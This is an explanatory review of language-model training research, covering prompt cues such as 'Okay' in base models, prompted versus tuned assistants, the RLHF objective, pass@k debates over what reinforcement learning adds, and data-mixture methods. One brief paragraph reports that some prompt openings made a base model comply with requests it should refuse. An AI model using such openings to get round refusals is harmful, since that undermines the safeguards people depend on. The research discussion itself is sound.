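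The cue also made Olmo's answers longer, from an average of about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings produced answers about twice as long as the cue's, yet those answers were right less often than answers with no cue. When the researchers cut all answers off at the same length, answers with the cue were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

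The same prompt could be the start of a short-answer exercise or of a page of worked reasoning, and without a cue Olmo produced some of each. More than half of its answers began with a single line break, after which it often answered at once or restated the problem, and only 25% of the answers that began this way were correct. Another 29% began with a blank line, nearly always followed by "Okay", and 72% of those were correct.

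### Tracing the cue to the training data

In Olmo's mid-training data, 83% of the thinking traces begin with "Okay". To test whether this was the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the mid-training from the same checkpoint.

| Opening | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" then attached to questions |
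|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

With the original data, a model made to begin its answer with "Chicken" responded to a factoring problem by inventing a puzzle about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, it solved the problem. With the same edit to the full 100 billion tokens, the model reached 76.9% when starting with "Chicken", about what the released model reaches with "Okay". The effect also appeared in SmolLM3.

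"Okay" still worked as a cue after being removed from this data, because the first stage of pretraining had already given it some effect. Breaking the connection required giving the word another use. In the last column, "Okay" replaced "Question:" in short exercises, and the model then responded to the cue by writing a new question.

The cue doesn't have to be common in the thinking traces. "Hmm" opened only 13 of about 149,000 traces, yet it worked almost as well as "Okay". This fits the document account better than the password account, since ordinary pretraining text would be enough to teach a model that someone who begins with "Hmm" is about to think something through.

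Instructions can also work by association. In another run, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", and the nonsense phrase then worked as well as the real instruction. The MATH-500 score rose from 6.4% to 16.5% with the prompt "Think duck duck goose", and from 12.2% to 14.9% with "Think step by step". Part of the first gain may be a general difference between the two runs, since the score for "Think step by step" also rose even though the edit had removed that phrase.

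The findings only partly support the view that ability comes from pretraining. The cue already helped Olmo at the end of the first stage, but its advantage grew during mid-training, when the model was trained on thousands of examples of the behavior the cue brings out. Developers could just as easily have used those examples in post-training.

### Where the cue fails

Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored no more than 2% on MATH-500 with any opening that Wang and colleagues tried. Four worked examples raised its score to 18.7%, but adding "Okay" after them lowered it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been trained heavily on mathematical text, gained only 2 or 3 points from its best openings.

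By contrast, worked examples alone lowered the scores of both Olmo and Qwen. With four examples and no cue, Olmo-3-7B scored 38.8%, slightly less than with no examples, and Qwen3-14B scored 52.3%, 20 points less. Adding the cue after the examples raised the scores to 67.5% and 83.0%. The examples were short textbook solutions, and a model that continues in that style will stop before it has checked its work. Researchers often measure base models with few-shot prompts, and these results show that such prompts can greatly understate what a model can do.

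The base model with its cue also scores well below the fully post-trained models. It scored 77.9% on MATH-500, compared with 92.1% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and 96.5% for the reasoning version. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer post-training may add abilities that no cue brings out.

They also tried openings on requests that a model should refuse. An apology made the base model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Their mathematics cue made its refusals more selective, and some other openings led it to comply. A prompt can therefore make a base model refuse far more or far less often, so prompting is a weak form of control if users can choose the prompt.

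### Where prompted assistants fall short

To test conversation, Zhao and colleagues compared base models given the URIAL prompt with official tuned models on MT-Bench. Each cell gives the scores for the first and second replies.

| Model | Base with URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49, 5.86 | 7.31, 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61, 6.61 | 7.37, 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71, 5.09 | 8.96, 8.51 |
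| GPT-4 | 7.96, 5.04 | 8.96, 9.03 |

Prompted base models outscore their tuned versions on first replies only for the two older open models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the prompted score barely changed, while the tuned score rose by 1.6 points. Meta's post-training may have improved, or the same three examples may have drawn out less of what a better base model could do, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

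Second replies were much worse, partly because the URIAL examples contain only single exchanges, so nothing in the prompt shows an assistant answering a follow-up. For Llama 3.1 8B, two-turn examples raised the second-reply score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, closing more than half of the gap to the tuned version's 7.73.

Adding more examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30, as the invented example would suggest if the model had by then settled on a kind of document. Choosing better examples helped more. With six examples, three of them picked by an automatic search, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on MT-Bench first replies, while its tuned version scored 8.27. But the search picked whichever examples raised the MT-Bench score, so 7.81 probably overstates how well the prompt would do on new questions.

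Some of URIAL's success came from how the software chose tokens, not from the prompt. Lin and colleagues set it to always take the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. It did much worse when the software sampled more freely. The tuned version did about equally well with every setting, so one benefit of tuning is that users don't have to find the right ones.

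GPT-4's pre-release testers had the same difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says in a footnote that the base model "proved challenging" for its expert testers to use effectively, so the company based its safety comparison on two tuned versions. OpenAI had recruited the testers for their knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, law and nuclear risk, and there is no reason to expect them to be good at steering a base model. The footnote is good evidence that base GPT-4 was hard to use, but it gives no measurements, and we can infer little from it about what a skilled prompter could have got from the model. Mayne remembers being the person at OpenAI whom colleagues asked for help with prompts, and notes that most users had no such person to ask.

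### Why tuned models still need prompting

Fine-tuning makes one kind of response the default, which is a disadvantage when a task needs another kind. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the base version of Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 answers from each. The tuned models strongly favored 7, and Meta's own tuned version chose it most of the time. The base model chose the numbers much more evenly. The tuned models were about ten times farther from an even spread, or more, by a standard measure.

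Pretraining encourages a base model to learn this, because the text includes tables of random digits, and a model gets the lowest loss on such a table by giving every digit the same probability. Even so, 7 was the base model's most common answer too. Preference training can magnify a small bias like this. The RLHF objective given earlier is at its maximum when the model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If β is 0.1 and the reward model scores 7 only 0.2 higher than the other numbers, 7 becomes more than seven times as likely relative to each of them.

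A better prompt recovers part of what tuning has hidden. When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, every model spread its numbers more evenly, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four tuned versions did slightly better than the base model. But the tuned models achieved this partly by avoiding repeats, whereas truly random lists of this length usually contain several, as the base model's did.

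Random numbers are easy to get from other software, so games are a more practical test. West and Potts had the models play hide and seek against an opponent that could see how likely they were to choose each hiding place. They scored each model by subtracting the percentage of rounds it lost from the percentage it won. A player equally likely to choose each place would score about 71. The 70B base model scored 51, and Meta's tuned version scored -38. These scores show how the tuned model tends to play with simple prompts, the only kind they used, and a better prompt might improve its play.

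Reinforcement learning can also make an ability depend on a particular prompt. After Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32B on mathematics with one prompt, it scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with that prompt, but 54.3% with another that requested the same reasoning and a boxed answer. Starting its answers with a blank line and "Okay" raised the score to 92.4%.

### A fair test of prompting against tuning

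Most of these comparisons were between a base model given a short prompt and a model tuned on far more examples. Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same examples, from 3 to 4,000 of them, either in the prompt or as training data. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on first replies. On second replies, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted model did worse than the base model with no examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model copies the style of the examples in its prompt too closely.

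Researchers could measure how much of tuning a prompt can replace by extending this design to long conversations, agentic work and tasks with checkable answers. They would start from a checkpoint trained without instruction data or worked reasoning, such as Olmo 3 at the end of its first stage. They would train one copy with supervised fine-tuning and a second with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They would leave a third copy's weights unchanged and use the same training problems to search for its best combination of framing, examples and opening tokens. The tuned copies would need an equally thorough prompt search, or the comparison would favor the base model. The researchers would then test all three on new problems, with the same limits on length and number of attempts.

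The researchers can't prove by searching that no better prompt exists, so they should plot the base model's score against the effort spent searching. If the score kept rising towards the tuned models' scores, tuning would mostly be saving users the trouble of finding the prompt. If it leveled off well below the tuned models' scores on some kinds of task, that would be strong evidence that those tasks need a change to the weights.

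## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or makes it reliable

A comparison between a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning can give different results depending on whether each model gets one attempt per problem or a thousand.

### Measuring success over many attempts

Researchers usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Making k attempts once and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. They instead draw a larger number of answers n, count the correct ones c, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers contains a correct one:

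pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a set of a. For example, if 2 of 128 answers are correct, pass@64 is 1 − (64 × 63)/(128 × 127), or about 75%.

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 2% of its attempts. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in 64 attempts is about 73% (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 increases thirtyfold, but pass@64 only increases from 73% to nearly 100%. The base model reaches 99% with 256 attempts, without any reinforcement learning. In this example, the large gain in pass@1 comes from solving problems more often that the base model could already solve occasionally.

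The same 2% average could come from a model that always solves 2 problems in 100 and never solves the rest. Its pass@64 would still be 2%, so training that raised its average to 60% would have enabled it to solve many problems it never solved before. Researchers look at how pass@k changes as k grows to distinguish these cases.

### What the training objective allows

There is also a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning can't add anything new. It rests on the solution to the RLHF objective, which the previous section gave without proof. For a single prompt, the objective is

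J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

where π₀ is the starting model, π the model in training, and r(y) the reward for answer y. Now define another distribution by multiplying the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and dividing by the total:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective makes π₀ cancel, leaving

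J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. The best possible result of training is therefore the starting model with its answers reweighted, and an answer that had probability zero at the start still has probability zero at the end.

This limit is weaker than it sounds because, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, answers normally start with a probability above zero. (Many tests do create zeros, because their sampling software drops the least likely tokens.) With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so reweighting could make a useless model useful by raising its success rate from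 2% to 99.8%. It would raise a rate of one in a million to about 2%.

In practice, the tighter limit is the one described earlier: training can reinforce only the answers that the model happens to sample.

The formula also implies that an ideal training run would raise the success rate on every problem the starting model had any chance of solving, so pass@k could not fall at any k. If it does fall in an experiment, the cause must be in the training process. For example, each run samples only a few answers, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, an update that helps with one problem can change its answers to others.

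### Base models that catch up

Pass@k did fall in the best-known experiments on this question, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B with versions of each that other researchers had trained by RLVR without supervised fine-tuning. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

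On all six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

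Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
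| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The fall at 256 attempts was modest and depended on the training algorithm. With three of the six algorithms compared, the trained model was level with or slightly ahead of the base model on new problems. It is safer to conclude from these runs that base models catch up with trained models than that they overtake them. Still, pass@256 also fell on the training problems, where an ideal optimizer would have raised it because the algorithm rewarded correct answers directly.

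They go further and argue that every reasoning path the trained model uses already exists in the base model. Part of their evidence is that the base model gives low perplexity to the trained model's answers, meaning it predicts their tokens well on average. They checked this on only two problems, and, more importantly, the average can be low even when a few crucial tokens are very unlikely. If a 1,000-token answer contains five choices to which the base model gives a probability of one in a thousand each, those five tokens raise the perplexity of the whole answer by only about 3.5%, yet the chance of making all five is one in 10¹⁵. The pass@k results are much better evidence, because they count answers that the base model actually wrote.

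A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they trained the same base model on the same problem set by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% compared with 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 (66.9% compared with 55.2%). Training on someone else's solutions can expose a model to steps it would rarely generate itself, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce those steps only after the model generates them.

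### ProRL and longer training

The main reply came from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a project at Nvidia. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, ProRL argues that base models catch up mainly in subjects where pretraining had already made them strong, and that reinforcement learning can add much more in other subjects.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained this series of models. Nvidia's researchers started from a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, and trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To stop the model from settling early on a narrow set of answers, they sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and kept a very small KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They also periodically replaced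 the reference model π₀ with a recent copy of the model in training. In the formula above, each replacement lets training multiply the odds of correct answers again.

*Scaling Up RL* reports that single-attempt scores rose by an average of 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning, because the starting model used the wrong answer format. It put its answers in a box, as is usual in mathematics, instead of the answer tags the puzzles required, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. On harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. The paper attributes this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggests adding fine-tuning data.

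None of these scores shows what the starting model could do with thousands of attempts. Wu and colleagues ran that test, and four of them had also worked on ProRL. They gave both models up to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark, on 3,404 questions. These are the counts for ProRL's second version:

| | Trained model solved it | Trained model never solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
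| Starting model never solved it | 48 | 793 |

The trained model lost nearly four questions for every one it gained. The starting model had left far fewer questions unsolved than solved, so this ratio makes the training look worse than it was. The trained model lost about 7% of the questions that the starting model could solve and gained about 6% of those that it couldn't. Some of the unsolved questions test factual knowledge, which practice at reasoning can hardly supply. Chance also moves questions between solved and unsolved when a model solves them only once in several thousand attempts, although chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

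Results varied widely between puzzles. On a hard graph-coloring task, the first version of ProRL solved 96% of the questions with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. These three tasks are the best evidence for Nvidia's argument, but they are a small part of the results.

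ProRL is also a poor test of what reinforcement learning adds to a base model, because its starting model had learned from R1, whose reasoning came from reinforcement learning. Some of the ability that Nvidia's training failed to extend may therefore have come from earlier reinforcement learning.

### Guesses, contamination and the length of training

Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success at large k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Guessing should also help base models more than RL-trained models, because base models' final answers vary more.

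Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from correct reasoning by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, those it got right on fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6.

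Such solutions are hard to judge. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct is for a problem about a town of 900 residents, which asks how many own all four of certain items. The model used the right formula but wrote 1,924 instead of 2,024 for one total and 805 instead of 905 for another. The two mistakes cancel, so it reached the right answer, 73. That is much better than a blind guess, but a strict marker would not accept it. The programming results are useful here because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess, and the base models caught up in programming too.

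Contamination could distort the comparison in either direction. If test problems were in the reinforcement-learning data, the trained model would look better than it should. Before training, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, removed problems that duplicated the 2022 and 2023 AIME, and their base model still caught up with the trained one at 256 attempts. If solutions were in the pretraining text, the base model might occasionally recall one and seem able to solve the problem by reasoning. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's pretraining data, so researchers can't rule this out. The programming problems are less likely to be in that data, since they date from August 2024 to January 2025 and most are newer than the Qwen2.5 base models.

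Longer training doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In the run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling as training continued. Wu and colleagues found that a model's coverage on two benchmarks rose partway through training but ended lower than it started. But these runs were short by the standards of the leading laboratories. The longest in the table above used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

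### What changes inside the model

The pass@k studies count successes without looking at what training did to the network. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked inside with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which a person can recognize. They trained one autoencoder on the base model and all its later checkpoints together, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. (Their "base" was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned.)

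Most of the change was in about ten features, in the layers nearest the output. The features that grew stronger responded to elements such as arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. The team graded answers in two ways, one requiring answer tags and one ignoring them. After a short run of reinforcement learning, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the score that ignored tags rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened features directly to the original model's activity, with no training, gave a strict score of 19.2% and a score of 33.3% when tags were ignored.

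An experiment with another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, tested whether the base model could already solve the problems that training fixed. The base model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got them right after reinforcement learning. When sampled 64 times on each of these problems, the base model solved all 29.

This was an easy test to pass because the base model already succeeded on 23.5% of its attempts at these problems. Finding no exceptions among 29 problems is also consistent with the base model being unable to solve as many as one in ten such problems.

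Longer training had a larger effect. When Du and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model for another 2,000 steps without letting the learning rate decay, the score that ignored tags rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Answer tags can't explain this improvement, though it may be smaller than it looks, since the same starting model had scored 27.5% in the other test. The improvement doesn't conflict with the result on the 29 problems, because it is a gain in single-attempt accuracy and the team didn't check whether the starting model could solve the newly solved problems with more attempts.

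They also found features that the model seems to need for arithmetic. Switching these off in the trained model cut its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%. Forcing them on in the base model recovered only 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added, though the team could transfer the trained model's formatting. The arithmetic features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model.

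### A few hundred choices per answer

Zhang and colleagues investigated which tokens account for the gain from RLVR. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, where its single-attempt score rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised the score to 18.4%, which is about 90% of the gain.

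An opening word, like the cue described in the previous section, explained a smaller part of the improvement. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. The later insertions added another 5.2 points, and no simple rule reproduced them. The trained model wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, but forcing "Wait" at certain types of positions lowered the score to 4.5%. In one group of successful answers, three-quarters of the insertions were ordinary changes of wording.

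The paper's subtitle calls these "a few decisions the base model would not make". The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is about 250 insertions per answer. Most of them probably don't matter, but nobody has identified which ones do.

The team also tried to get the gain from the base model alone by favoring whole answers to which it already assigned high probability. This helped on the easier MATH-500 problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. So on hard problems, reinforcement learning must do more than make the base model's likely answers more likely. This fits the formula derived earlier, in which the extra weight depends on whether an answer is right and not on how likely it was.

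With more attempts, the combined model did something that neither model did by itself.

| Qwen3-4B, 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Combined | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The base and trained models finished level at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted, but the combination was 6 points ahead of both. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but falls just short of significance over the base model. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer didn't help. These results suggest that training taught the model useful choices and, separately, made its answers less varied, which reduced its successes at large k. If these effects cancel at 256 attempts, the equal scores could be mistaken for evidence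 that the model learned nothing.

### New strategies from known steps

In all these studies, the researchers didn't know exactly what data the base model had been trained on. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a small language of 20 symbols. Each symbol can expand into certain strings, which can contract back into that symbol. The researchers pretrained a small model from scratch on chains of single steps. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to one target symbol, rewarding it only when it ended on the right symbol in the right format.

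The model had 256 tokens for each answer. At the easiest of five levels, a solution written one step at a time fits within that limit. At the other four it is too long, so the model has to combine steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can go straight from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained no combined steps like this.

On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning on the three easier levels, it solved problems at all levels with 16 attempts. The researchers could check how it did this because every step either follows from the rules or doesn't. The model first became more reliable at single steps, then began to use valid shortcuts, and later reused the same shortcuts on new problems.

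Fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers improved it faster than reinforcement learning at first, but then stalled. A successful answer can include an invalid step that didn't affect the result, and fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole answer. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of steps that appear mostly in failed attempts at the same problem, so it gradually removed the invalid steps.

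Whether the model could develop shortcuts still depended on its pretraining text. When contractions rarely followed one another in that text, the model never reliably developed shortcuts, even if the total number of contractions was the same.

The researchers repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, using the task of simplifying logic circuits. They first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, then used reinforcement learning. On four levels where the circuits were too long to simplify one gate at a time, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits with 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any with 1,024. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly used a kind of shortcut that no demonstration had included and no training problem had required.

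This is the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can add reasoning ability, but the problems were difficult because of the length limit. With a higher limit, the starting models could perhaps have solved many of them one step at a time. If so, training gave them the ability to do several steps at once. That can matter a great deal for a long problem, but it differs from learning to solve problems they could not have solved at any length.

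### Predicting the gain from the base model

To predict when reinforcement learning might build new combinations, Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring before training how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each necessary step by itself. If both are high, reinforcement learning should mainly make successes more frequent. If the model knows the steps but rarely completes a solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it doesn't know the steps, it needs other training first.

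Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit (so 9 becomes 2). Each problem requires two to four operations in a row. Qu taught small models one or both operations, with or without some examples of combining them, and then trained every version with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows percentages before and after reinforcement learning for two of the three models.

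| Taught beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 | Gemma-3-1B, pass@1 | Gemma-3-1B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, never combined | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |
| Both, and 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 63.3 → 99.1 |
| Both, and 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 98.7 → 99.8 |

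Qwen could perform both operations perfectly, but it failed to learn because it never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. Gemma seemed just as unlikely to learn beforehand, but it did. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, so a success rate of roughly one in 20,000 attempts was enough for learning to begin.

The table also helps to reconcile the earlier results. When a model starts strong, pass@64 has little room to rise and most of the gain is in pass@1, much as in the studies of competition mathematics. When it starts weak but not at zero, both rise a lot. Sixty-four attempts is few by the standards of Wu and colleagues, though, and with a few thousand, the original Qwen model might have solved some of the problems that reinforcement learning seemed to add.

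Qu's measure of the separate steps did less well. Qu acknowledges that it hasn't yet been shown to predict anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions predicts. Some models that learned an operation only from combined examples could use it inside a longer solution but failed when asked for it alone.

### When a combination counts as a new ability

The disagreement has narrowed, and both sides now accept that reinforcement learning depends on successes the model can already achieve, at least on easier problems. They also accept that it often makes those successes far more frequent without extending what the model can solve in thousands of attempts. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that larger-scale training or tasks with many turns might extend what models can solve. Abdulsalam and colleagues think reinforcement learning taught their models new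 strategies, but they also say that pretraining had to supply the ingredients.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Every complicated skill combines simpler ones, so if no combination of known steps counted as new, training could never add an ability, but if every combination did, raising a success rate from 20% to 90% would count too. A combination can reasonably be called new if the starting model almost never produces it within a stated number of attempts and response length, even with a good prompt, and the trained model can use it on problems unlike those it practiced. The circuit shortcuts largely meet this standard, although nobody searched for better prompts. Most of the gains in competition mathematics don't, because the starting model can achieve them too when given a few hundred attempts.

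The number of attempts a model gets in a test should depend on the test's purpose. Extra attempts help little when the user can't recognize the right answer. But someone trying to break into a computer system can tell at once whether an attempt worked, and may be willing to make a thousand. In that case, testing only the base model's first answer would badly underestimate what it can do.

An experiment could settle the remaining question, which is factual. It should start from a base model with published training data, such as Olmo 3 after its first stage of training, so that researchers can search the data for the solutions. The tasks should be to write programs that must pass thorough hidden tests, which a model can't pass by guessing, and they should range from ones that take two known steps to ones that take an agent hundreds of turns.

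Researchers would first search for good prompts and give the base model perhaps 100,000 attempts at each task. For success rates too low to measure directly, they could start the model partway through a known solution, as Qu proposes, and estimate its chance of completing each stretch. They would then train one copy with long reinforcement learning that moves from easy tasks to hard ones, and fine-tune another on its own successes. The base model would get enough extra attempts at the test tasks to use as much computing as the training did.

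Suppose a model trained with reinforcement learning could solve new tasks in a few attempts, while its base model failed even with extra attempts and had an estimated chance of success below one in a million. The training would then have added ability by any useful definition. If the base model solved the same tasks with its extra attempts, the training would have saved users a very long search.

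## What the data mixture decides about ability

In Qu's experiment, reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate from 6% to 45% with 100 extra training examples, but the model learned nothing without them. Developers make similar choices on a much larger scale when they set the data mixture, often before anyone knows what post-training will need.

### How developers choose the weights

Training a full-size model on dozens of mixtures and keeping the best would cost far too much, so most methods use small "proxy" models instead. *FastMix* (2026) describes two earlier methods. DoReMi trained one small model and adjusted each data source's weight according to the model's loss on it. RegMix trained hundreds of proxies, each on its own mixture, and fitted a regression that predicts performance from the mixture weights.

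Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind Olmo 3, which has four steps.

1. Divide the text into m sources or topics. Draw at least 3(m + 1) random mixtures, centered on the proportions in which the text naturally occurs, and train a model with 30 million weights on each for 3 billion tokens.
2. Test every proxy on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. The score is −log₂ of the probability the proxy gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower is better. This can separate models that are too small to answer most questions correctly.
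3. For each task i, fit the formula fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(aᵢ · p), where p is the list of weights and aᵢ holds one coefficient per source. The lower a source's coefficient, the more that source helps with the task.
4. Find the mixture that minimizes the average of fᵢ(p) plus λ · KL(p ‖ p₀), with no weight pⱼ above kNⱼ/R. Here p₀ is the natural mixture, Nⱼ the number of tokens available from source j, R the length of the final run in tokens, and k the number of times the model may read the same text (four in most of the experiments).

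With 24 topics, this takes 75 proxies. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per weight per token, training them all takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 7% of the compute needed to train one model with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens.

The limit on repetition strongly affects the mixture. As the team loosened it, the share of web pages about software development kept rising and the share about literature fell. Under a tight limit, literature got part of its weight because there was too little of the text that raised test scores more. The KL term, which keeps the mixture close to the natural one, worsened the predicted scores but improved the final models, which suggests that the predictions are only rough.

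On a set of 64 sources, the best mixture found with this method took about 20,000 training steps to match the natural mixture's performance at 61,000. This result is for the 52 test tasks and a model with no post-training. If none of the tasks involves drafting contracts, the method has no basis for giving weight to text that helps only with that.

The method also assumes that a mixture that ranks high for small models will rank high for large ones. The rank correlation with billion-weight models was about 0.9 for proxies with 30 million weights and 0.73 for proxies with a million. The models people use are far larger than a billion weights, and *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that mixtures tuned on small models may not scale well. The best mixture may also change during training. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) predicted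 the best mixture for several stages of training and got better results than with a single fixed one, although its largest model also had only a billion weights.

### Six years of data and six years of model design

In September 2026, two researchers compared how much better data and better models had each contributed to progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public text collection, from GPT-2 and OpenWebText to OLMo 2 and UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of these from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, then measured how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to reach the same average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. At the largest budget, they credited data with a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and model changes with a 3.7-fold gain.

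Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold improvement, but the researchers estimate the joint improvement at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. On those figures, switching to the 2025 model recipe would have cut computing by only about a fifth for someone who already had the 2025 data.

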